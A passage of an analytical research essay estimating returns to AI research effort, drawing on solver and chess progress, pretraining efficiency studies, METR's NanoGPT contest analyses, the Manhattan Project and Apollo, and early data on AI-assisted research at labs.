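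Growth seems to have slowed more recently. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) puts the total gain at 780,000-fold by 2015. If that figure is comparable with the one for 2013, speed rose by only about a third in two years, a rate that would double it every four to five years.

New hardware may be reviving progress in linear programming. In 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, because these chips are poorly suited to typical problems, whose tables of numbers are mostly zeros. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a solver designed for graphics processors. At moderate accuracy, it solved 382 of 383 test problems, typically in 4.4 seconds, while an earlier solver for the same kind of chip solved 376, typically in 11.1 seconds. The gain came from software, but researchers would have had little reason to seek it without the new chips.

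Effort may be growing faster too. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new solvers from Alibaba, Huawei, Lenovo and other companies since 2019, some of which already rank among the best. It gives no staff numbers or budgets, so it can't show whether returns have improved.

### How closely these fields resemble AI

Measured research effort grew about tenfold for Stockfish, sixfold for SAT and fourfold for linear programming. These increases are between 2 and 3.5 doublings, spread over one or two decades, so they provide almost no evidence about coordinating a suddenly enlarged workforce.

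Experiments in these fields also take much less computation and time. Testing a SAT solver on 400 competition problems takes at most 23 days of processor time, which researchers can spread over many machines and finish in hours, whereas a frontier training run can take months. Waiting times and compute shortages should therefore limit AI research more than they limited work on solvers. AI could then have lower returns at high effort even if the measured values of r were the same.

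But AI may have more room for new gains, because its developers keep moving to harder tasks. According to Koch and colleagues, better algorithms typically first make an integer program solvable, then software and hardware both speed it up, and once it is easy, most further gains come from hardware. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became 12 times as fast on integer programs overall, but 528 times as fast on those that had taken more than 27 hours.

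Another difficulty is that people tend to study fields with good records. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* takes its solver data from a survey by Katja Grace and notes that linear programming, unlike some other fields she examined, was commercially valuable for a long time. The paper also reports no related field that improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that some areas of computer science have stagnated while others have advanced rapidly.

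A commenter on the chess proposal makes a similar objection, arguing that chess has a long, smooth record because its programmers accumulated many small tricks, while in other fields one discovery made an impossible task easy, or decades passed with almost no progress in software. The proposal's author replies that returns in several fields would still be some evidence about neural networks. That is reasonable, but three fields chosen partly for their good records are a small and unrepresentative sample.

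## How a changing mix of AI research alters overall returns

Computer chess and SAT solving are narrow fields, whereas AI research covers many kinds of work. Some researchers design network architectures or optimizers (the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training). Others filter data, write low-level code for chips, fine-tune finished models, build scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks) or create synthetic environments for training models. A single r averages over all these activities, so it can stay constant for years even as each one runs out of improvements.

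### A steady average made of fading parts

Suppose AI research consists of two activities whose efficiency gains multiply, so the doublings of efficiency from each can be added together. The first activity yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency the first time total research input doubles, and 0.3 fewer with each further doubling of input. As its yield declines, researchers move to the second activity, whose yield rises as they arrive and later declines in the same way.

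| Doubling of research input | Efficiency doublings, first activity | Efficiency doublings, second activity | Overall r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2nd | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3rd | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4th | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5th | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6th | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7th | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8th | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9th and 10th | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first five doublings of research effort (a 32-fold rise), r is exactly 1.2, so the totals don't show that the first activity is exhausted. If no third activity opens, r then falls to zero. A thousandfold increase in effort raises efficiency about 220-fold, compared with 4,000-fold if r had stayed at 1.2. Without the second activity, the gain would have stopped at eightfold.

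The forecast also depends on what makes new research activities possible. If research itself does, a larger workforce might keep r constant. If larger computers or discoveries in other fields do, a decade of steady returns is weak evidence that returns would hold through ten doublings of effort within a year.

A public contest to train the small language model NanoGPT as fast as possible offers one example of a changing research mix. In an April note, METR (2026) classified 77 successive records, which together cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Early records came mostly from changes to the architecture. Contestants then turned to attention mechanisms and running work in parallel, and later increasingly to optimizers and chip code. The share of records based on ideas invented in the contest also rose, from one of the first 20 to a third of the later ones.

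In a July study of the same contest, METR (2026) estimated that inventing a change took about eight times as much effort per 1% speed-up as importing one. Each 1% speed-up cost about $200 of labor in the early phase, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research, and about $2,500 afterward. That later cost hardly changed while training speed doubled, although METR doubts that this would last over a wider range. The effort figures are rough because they come from two interviews and a language model's guesses, and they leave out the work of developing the imported ideas.

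### Two changes behind most pretraining gains

The study of 231 language models used in several estimates of r implies that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations produced that gain.

Researchers first ran ablations, undoing one improvement at a time in a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. The largest gain in these ablations was 1.87-fold, from a different way of normalizing signals inside the network, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older type of network), predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. The measured improvement was 7.9-fold, or about 3 doublings instead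 of 4.4. Adding up gains from separate activities, as in the two-activity example, can therefore exaggerate the total.

In experiments with LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2017 training runs, it was about 77-fold. Undoing later improvements to the transformer, by contrast, barely changed how performance scaled with compute. A second change that mattered more at large scale came around 2022, when developers learned to increase training data in step with model size, following the Chinchilla scaling laws.

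| Source of gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The total gain is sensitive to the extrapolation, which extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Raising or lowering the difference between the two scaling exponents by a quarter gives totals ranging from 485 to almost 36,000. The finding that two changes dominate is less sensitive, since they account for most of the gain throughout that range.

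In these results, r depends heavily on what counts as progress. Counting the full 3,360-fold gain gives a growth rate of 0.74 a year and, with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, an r of 0.86. Counting only the last 2.6-fold gain gives a growth rate of 0.09 a year and an r of 0.10, which matches the lowest of Tadepalli's estimates.

Estimates of r also depend on the baseline used to measure efficiency. As transformers of the same design are made larger, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because it widens with scale, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer does not grow at all. Dividing the growth rate measured against LSTMs by the growth in staff gives an r of 0.57, even though nobody discovered anything during that period. On fixed hardware, that part of r would disappear.

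But an r of 0.10 is probably too low even for fixed hardware. METR cites two analyses of the small NanoGPT task, and both find that the arithmetic needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. That is a growth rate of about 0.5, more than five times the 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023, ran no experiments on data, and left out many smaller innovations.

Data could be a large omission. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 at small scale and attributes most of the improvement to data, but warns against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says better data may explain most software progress. If so, future returns depend on which kind of data work remains. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text brings a one-time gain, but that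 developers may be able to keep producing more data for later training, partly through automation.

### Gains outside pretraining

Some of the newer activities start after pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed early examples and estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and typically required a one-time use of less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

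| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator | over 20-fold | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9-fold | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26-fold | 200 times |

The figures come from other researchers' published results on particular benchmarks, so they do not measure general ability. Davidson and colleagues also did not know how much of the techniques' gains would remain when the techniques were combined. If the gains overlap as those from pretraining improvements do, Eth and Davidson raised r too much when they doubled it for post-training.

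Later developments suggest that these activities remained productive. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Those models learn largely through reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check their attempts, a method that added little to language models' abilities a few years earlier. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of progress across all of model development, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. With staff growth of 0.86, these rates give r values of 1.5 and 2.7. The difference of 1.2 between them is larger than the amount by which most estimates of r exceed 1.

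If a technique makes each automated researcher better but needs ten times as much compute to run, the same chips can run only a tenth as many. Progress in inference efficiency may offset this, but it is uneven. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. Researchers who tracked only the fastest-falling prices would greatly overestimate r.

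### What AI agents can reach

Automation may change the mix further, because AI does not find every kind of improvement equally easy. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples with a robot that is fast but short. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the robot's reach, H and M the spending on humans and on AI agents, and u and v the rates at which each finds improvements. The share still to be found is

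h e^(−uH − vM) + (1 − h) e^(−uH)

Only people can reduce the second term. Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find those ten times as fast as people do (h = 0.4, u = 0.1, v = 1).

| Units of spending | Share found by agents alone | Share found by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 50 | 40% | 99% |

After one unit of spending, agents look more than twice as productive as people, but a thousandfold increase in their budget raises their result only from 25% to 40%. A lab with these numbers should spend about 1.8 units on agents, then the rest of its budget on human research. Early gains are therefore a poor guide to the improvements that remain. Jones's law, with its constant exponents, still fits the humans in this model but not the agents.

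Better AI reaches higher, so each generation brings another jump. In the simplest version of the model, AI sustains its own progress only if the improvements just within its reach extend the next generation's reach by more than the previous extension. Suppose reach has just risen from 40% to 50%. If each new percentage point adds 0.6 points in the next generation, the later steps are 6, 3.6 and 2.2 points, and reach never passes 65%. If each point adds 1.2, the steps keep growing. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how much each new point actually adds.

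METR's July study partly fits the short-robot picture. It let agents spend up to $10,000 each on the NanoGPT contest, and the two best models found real speed-ups of only 1% to 1.5%. The contest's maintainer described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs." But the newer models' results were still improving after thousands of dollars, roughly with the logarithm of spending, so they had not reached a firm limit.

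The ceiling on what models can achieve also rises between generations. METR's study does not cover the models released since, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related optimizer task, scored by how much of a fixed performance gap each run closed. Fable 5 closed 82%, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, one of the two best models in METR's study. This is strong evidence that a new model can find improvements that its predecessor could not, but it doesn't show whether the gain from each generation will be larger than the last.

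Shallow improvements can also add up to a large speed-up. In METR's April classification, shallow and moderate changes together produced about a 21-fold speed-up, out of a total of 31-fold, which is almost 90% of the doublings. Many of these changes, however, used tools and techniques that other people had worked hard to develop.

### The pull toward cheap, checkable work

Agents do best where they can test ideas quickly and cheaply. Cunningham and Shetty expect them to find more improvements in prompting and scaffolding than in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect larger gains in running models efficiently than in designing architectures. If labs assign most of their automated labor to the tasks it does well, the mix of research will shift toward work that is easy to check.

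At first this would probably raise r, since agents would quickly make improvements that people had found too tedious to pursue. The later effect depends on how the system's parts combine. Suppose a system has two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and agents can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the whole system more than twice as efficient.

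When agents can improve only one of two processes, r falls abruptly. If that process accounts for half the compute and its efficiency doubles twice with each doubling of research input, r for the whole system starts at 1.0. By the time research input has grown a little over threefold, the process is ten times as efficient and uses an eleventh of the compute, so r for the system is 0.18, even though returns within the process have not changed. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

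Some research activities have limited room for improvement. If chip code already achieves half of the hardware's potential, its performance can at most double, however many agents work on it. A lab would respond by moving people and better agents to the remaining bottleneck, so r need not stay low. There is little direct evidence on how labs divide automated labor between activities, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for records of which algorithms benefit most from AI assistance.

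### Whether new paradigms restore high returns

The opposing view is that research escapes diminishing returns by changing direction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as another age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). The transformer and, in chess, neural networks show how much progress one new direction can bring. Automated researchers might find the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a system built for narrow optimization could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples and so speed up progress in general.

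Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support this view. They imply that rare, large changes matter more than steady refinement, so progress need not be ending when small improvements become scarcer. But the results also weaken the view, because these large changes can look modest in small experiments. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might overlook a change as important as the transformer, or find it and lack the compute to benefit.

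Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the same results. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they had reason to look mainly for methods that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would look for other methods, and past data would understate what they could find.

New research activities would have to appear quickly to keep r constant. In the two-activity example, r stays at 1.2 only if another equally rich activity appears every four doublings of research input. At the 2.3-fold yearly growth of OpenAI's staff, four doublings take a little over three years. That is close to the spacing of the transformer in 2017, better-balanced training in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If research input jumped a thousandfold, ten doublings would happen in the time it takes to start the automated researchers, so two or three new activities would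 have to appear almost at once.

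## What happened when research budgets surged

The closest precedents for such a jump are crash programs, in which governments multiplied the money and staff behind one goal within a few years. The best known are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. These programs show how fast an organization can grow and which steps extra money could not speed up. But they are a poor guide to λ, because no one knows how long either goal would have taken on an ordinary budget.

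### How fast the programs grew

The US government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December 1942, and the first test explosion took place in July 1945. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, up from almost nothing 22 months earlier, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013).

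Official spending figures, which a commenter posted under Wellerstein's article, begin in August 1942. They total $16 million for that year, $345 million for 1943, $939 million for 1944 and $610 million for 1945. Monthly spending rose about 125-fold in 20 months, from $0.9 million in December 1942 to $111 million in August 1944.

Much of the hiring only replaced people who had left. Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project employed about 485,000 people in all to build the wartime bombs. Average monthly turnover among construction workers was 17% at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, and 20% at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state. Copies of an AI system would not quit, so an automated workforce could grow without this replacement hiring.

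Apollo grew more slowly, from a larger base. Kantor and Whalley (2023) report in *Moonshot* that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966. NASA and its contractors employed about 41,000 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965. The group at the center of human spaceflight grew much faster, from 45 members in October 1958 to 3,345 in June 1963, a 74-fold increase, according to *Personnel Growth*, a table from a NASA history.

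The costs in the comparison below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in yearly spending | 58-fold, 1942 to 1944 | 8-fold, 1961 to 1966 (all of NASA) |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 | 411,000 (all of NASA and its contractors) |
| Time from approval to goal | 2 years 7 months | 8 years 2 months |
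| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak share of US economic output | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The Manhattan Project's monthly spending peaked 11 months before the test, and NASA's annual spending peaked three years before the landing. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, attribute the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's shift from development and procurement to operations. By then, the remaining work was largely a sequence of flights, and money was probably no longer the main constraint. Apollo is therefore some evidence that research can absorb only so much effort at once, although the budget may also have fallen for political reasons.

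### Several routes to one bomb

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which had to be made in a reactor. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders were considering four methods of producing these materials and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. James Conant, one of those leaders, argued that unforeseen delays could make one method six months or a year slower than another, so dropping some early might leave the project with the slowest.

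A simple model shows how much time such a strategy can save. In the model, each route takes two years plus a random delay, which averages four years and has the same chance of ending each month, however long it has already lasted. If the delays are independent, the average wait for the first success among n routes is 2 + 4/n years. The last column gives the effective λ.

| Routes pursued at once | Average time to first success | Effective λ |
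|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.33 |
| 16 | 2 years 3 months | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 2 years | 0.002 |

The first few extra routes save years, but the next several hundred save almost nothing because they can't shorten the two-year minimum. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s. They found that the value of additional attempts falls rapidly beyond three or four.

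That number should be higher when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analyzed projects with many possible approaches of this kind. If each approach has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with four independent attempts, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. AI research has many cheap, uncertain ideas, so it may resemble this case more than the choice between a few huge uranium plants.

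The Manhattan Project ended up combining its competing routes to enriched uranium. By the spring of 1944, none of the processes was enriching the material enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier rejected, for only the first stage of enrichment. The managers eventually ran uranium through three plants in turn, each enriching it further. Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel research missed this possibility because they assumed that managers would pick one winner. When routes can be combined, extra effort involves less duplication, and λ is higher than when only one route is used.

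### What could not be hurried

Copying a working design was quick. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, gave a contractor 90 days to build what amounted to 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant for thermal diffusion, and the new plant began production in early 1945.

Groves also saved time by starting construction before the research was finished and by skipping pilot plants. This saved less time than planned, because problems that a pilot plant might have revealed appeared in the full-scale plant instead. At the electromagnetic uranium plant, vacuum tanks leaked and magnet coils shorted out. The first four production units did not all run together until April 1944, four months late.

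Some discoveries had to wait until earlier steps were finished. The preferred design for a plutonium bomb fired one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. Los Alamos could not test reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had produced some, however many physicists it had. When the first sample arrived in April 1944, the laboratory found that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. A gun would have brought the pieces together too slowly, and the bomb would have fizzled.

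Once the problem was clear, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in two weeks around another design, implosion, which uses explosives to crush a plutonium core. The team did not settle the design until about the end of February 1945, and testing it took another four and a half months. This sequence supports the view that research can absorb only so much effort at once.

The project is at least as good evidence that physical inputs hold research back. Lenfle describes Los Alamos as desperate for samples of uranium and plutonium in early 1944. Its scientists were short of material for experiments, much as automated AI researchers might be short of compute.

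### A rough λ for the Manhattan Project

If a team has a fixed goal, Jones's law implies that the time required falls in proportion to R^λ. With T₀ and R₀ for the time and effort without a surge, and T₁ and R₁ for the actual figures,

λ = log(T₀/T₁) / log(R₁/R₀)

The actual time from Roosevelt's approval to the test, T₁, was 2.55 years. The project spent an average of about $656 million a year from January 1943 to July 1945. The other two numbers, the baseline effort and the time the bomb would have taken at that level of spending, are guesses. For the baseline, the table uses either the $16 million recorded for 1942 or the roughly $90 million that planners had proposed for 1943 before the Army took over. It combines each baseline with three guesses for the time.

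| Time without the surge | λ if the baseline is $16 million a year (41-fold rise) | λ if the baseline is $90 million a year (7-fold rise) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 20 years | 0.56 | 1.04 |

All six combinations are defensible, but they imply very different speedups. If λ stayed constant, a thousandfold increase in research effort would speed up progress 3.5-fold at the lowest value of λ and about 1,300-fold at the highest.

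Four forecasts from the time do not establish the baseline, because none of them described what would happen if funding stayed low. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that even with more funding there would be no bomb before 1945. Two months later a British committee thought one could be ready in about two years. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, the official who oversaw the early bomb research, considered a bomb possible in 1944, but by December he had moved the date to the first half of 1945.

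The project's original plan is a poor baseline for estimating λ because the planners probably underestimated how hard the task was. In the second half of 1942, physicists doubled their estimate of the material needed for a bomb, and in 1943 Oppenheimer warned that it would take three times as much as earlier estimates had indicated. The Congressional Research Service cites an early cost estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Actual spending in those years was $1.3 billion, almost nine times as much, and the bomb was still not ready. Without an adjustment for the harder task, these figures would imply a negative λ, as if the extra money had slowed the work down.

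Total spending is also a bad measure of research. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $74 million for Los Alamos and $70 million for other research and development, together less than 8% of the $1.89 billion spent through 1945. Most of the rest paid for building and running plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* puts Oak Ridge and Hanford's share of total spending at about 80%.

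Counting only research spending changes the estimate of λ again. If nearly all of the $16 million for 1942 paid for research, research spending rose less than threefold, to an average of about $43 million a year. With a ten-year baseline, that gives a λ of about 1.4. A value this high suggests that the calculation credits scientists with progress that depended on the plants. Estimates for AI can similarly credit researchers with progress that depended on more compute.

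### Studies with comparison groups

When a surge in research spending affected some places or industries more than others, economists can compare them instead of guessing a baseline. Studies of wartime and space research do this, but they measure wider economic effects rather than how quickly the research reached its goal.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Bush directed. Its spending was among the largest public investments in applied research the US had ever made. Using data on all the inventions the agency supported, they found that its funding set off the growth of local technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute them to the advantages of locating near other innovators and to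 self-reinforcing growth.

This is the most encouraging case for people who expect returns to persist. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes a wide-ranging effort that developed medical treatments as well as military technology. Scientists working on radar did not have to wait for those working on medicines, so the effort could expand by adding problems as well as by adding people to each one. The study can't show that λ was high, because local growth might continue for decades after a surge even if doubling the researchers on any one problem had barely sped up the solution.

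In their study of the space race, Kantor and Whalley had to account for the possibility that NASA chose industries that were already about to grow. They used declassified CIA reports to identify the technologies that the Soviet space program was developing, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. This showed which industries in which counties were suited to space work before the race began. They compared those industries and counties with others over the period from 1947 to 1992.

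NASA's money made the favored industries bigger but not more productive. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, output and capital grew by roughly 35% to 50%. He and Whalley found little sign of higher productivity, even decades later, or of benefits to other industries nearby. Their 2023 working paper estimated that each dollar of contractor spending raised local manufacturing output by about $1.60, but by the time of the interview the estimate had fallen to about 30 cents. The published version, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), describes the program's economic effects as only modest.

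A fivefold revision of the main figure is one reason for caution. Another is that the working paper leaves out NASA's own laboratories, universities and effects outside manufacturing, so it may miss some of the technological benefits. The results also do not mean that the research had low returns for Apollo itself, which reached the Moon. In Kantor's interpretation, the program sped up the development of existing ideas without adding much new knowledge. If so, a surge in research spending can speed up one project without raising productivity in the wider economy.

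Spending is also an unreliable measure of research effort because the supply of scientists responds slowly to demand, so new funding partly raises the salaries of those already working. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found in US survey data that wages rose significantly after government research spending increased, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher salaries also make research more expensive for companies without government contracts, so some of the additional public research displaces private research.

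The same effect makes λ look too low when research labor is measured by spending. Suppose that a budget rises tenfold, pay rises by half, and progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. Dividing the logarithm of the speedup by the logarithm of the budget growth gives a λ of 0.40. But the number of researchers has risen only 6.7-fold, and using that figure instead gives 0.48. Automated researchers draw no salary, so a lab that added them would not lose part of the increase to higher pay.

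### A surge without a single goal

After the 1973 oil embargo, the US government rapidly expanded energy research. From 1975 to 1980 it spent an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as the Apollo program's yearly average. According to the Congressional Research Service, most observers consider the results less successful than those of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research had similar funding but different tasks. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back. Energy researchers had to find a variety of new sources that were clean and commercially viable, and these goals sometimes conflicted. The government would use the bombs and spacecraft, but the new energy technologies had to appeal to private buyers.

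Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too uncertain. It closed in 1986 after oil prices had fallen, and environmental problems, poor administration and a lack of support from President Reagan also contributed to the closure. The case supports the view that progress depends on tasks that adding researchers can't accomplish, but it is weak evidence about research itself, since a technology can improve and still fail to compete with cheap oil.

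### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded. Kantor and Whalley note in a footnote that President Nixon called in 1971 for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer. In 2022, President Biden relaunched the "Cancer Moonshot", which had begun under President Obama. Cancer treatment has improved, but a surge of money did not quickly solve the problem.

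Selecting only successful programs can greatly inflate estimates of λ. Suppose that three programs each increase research effort 40-fold. One then progresses four times as fast as before, and the other two do not speed up. The successful program has a λ of about 0.38, while the average for all three is about 0.13. A fair estimate would need a list of surges compiled without regard to their results, and the cases here do not come from such a list.

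The famous programs also started with much of the necessary science. The main facts about nuclear fission were public by 1940, although large gaps remained. When Groves asked scientists in October 1942 how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, they answered that they could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, they knew roughly what they were trying to build. AI researchers can also set definite targets, such as halving the cost of a training run, but a thousandfold gain in efficiency might require ideas that no one has yet had. A surge would probably work less well for research that depends on new ideas than it did for programs with a known goal.

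Another difference is that both programs bought equipment as fast as they hired people. The electromagnetic plant needed so much copper for its magnets that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead. By the end of the war, the Oak Ridge site was using a seventh of the country's electricity output. A software intelligence explosion, by contrast, would have to run on existing chips. The closest equivalent would be a Manhattan Project with a hundred times as many physicists but no new plants, which could not have produced a bomb.

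None of these cases tests whether returns fall as a technology nears its limits, because the engineers were mostly building the first working versions. The cases also don't test a feedback loop in which progress speeds up further research. Progress on the bomb and on rockets did not itself supply more researchers or automate design work. Growth in research effort depended on decisions by presidents and Congress, and spending fell once the main work was done.

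## What AI research done partly by AI has shown so far

Presidents and legislators decided how fast the Manhattan Project and Apollo grew, but AI systems now do part of the research at the companies developing them, so progress can increase research input without new hiring. The past year brought the first data on this. But more code doesn't necessarily speed up research, and even if research speeds up, returns (r) may not be higher, because they also depend on how much research input rose.

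### More code, somewhat faster work

Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Workers' estimates of their own speed-up are lower. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that they worked about four times as fast, and technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Thomas Kwa infers from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, according to a summary of his argument in METR's *Notes*.

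OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agent use, code, experiments and model capability separately, so it can show where they grow at different rates. Token use, for example, grew much faster than experiments did.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate how much work agents take over. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from benchmark scores that the best models of September should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's estimates from actual use inside OpenAI and Google are about 12 and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which makes an 80% threshold harder to reach. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold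 is a good reason not to treat task lengths estimated from benchmarks as a measure of research input.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models predict text. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages that teach it to reason and follow instructions. Raschka (2026) explains the measure in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, then average the results. This average is the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

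OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has risen by about 17% a year since. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

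The earlier trend was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests an explanation that doesn't require AI to have contributed to the research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026. It then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and afterward used compute that was already available. gw is not certain of this but treats it as the default hypothesis.

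The fitted lines imply a total fall of roughly 0.2 since late 2022, or 0.05 a year. The recent pace is about seven times the earlier trend but about three times that average, so catching up could account for much of the acceleration. If it accounts for all of the acceleration, the pace should drop again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Some of the change may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that the sample is small, that Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came too early to cause the break in 2026, though it could have made the earlier trend look too flat. Training on more code would also lower the loss on code more than it improved the model overall. Data can matter a lot. In small-scale tests reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*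 (Patel and Han, 2026), better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

### Why the loss record does not reveal r

Estimating r from the loss record requires knowing how much of the fall in loss came from software and how much research input rose. OpenAI published neither figure. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help separate the effect of software from that of hardware.

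The estimate of r depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold rise in effective compute lowers this loss by 0.1. At the recent pace, effective compute would then be growing 36-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold, software contributed about sevenfold. If training compute grew 20-fold, software contributed less than twofold. Dividing the natural log of software's contribution by Ho and Whitfill's figure for the growth of research input, 1.15 a year, gives an r of 1.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

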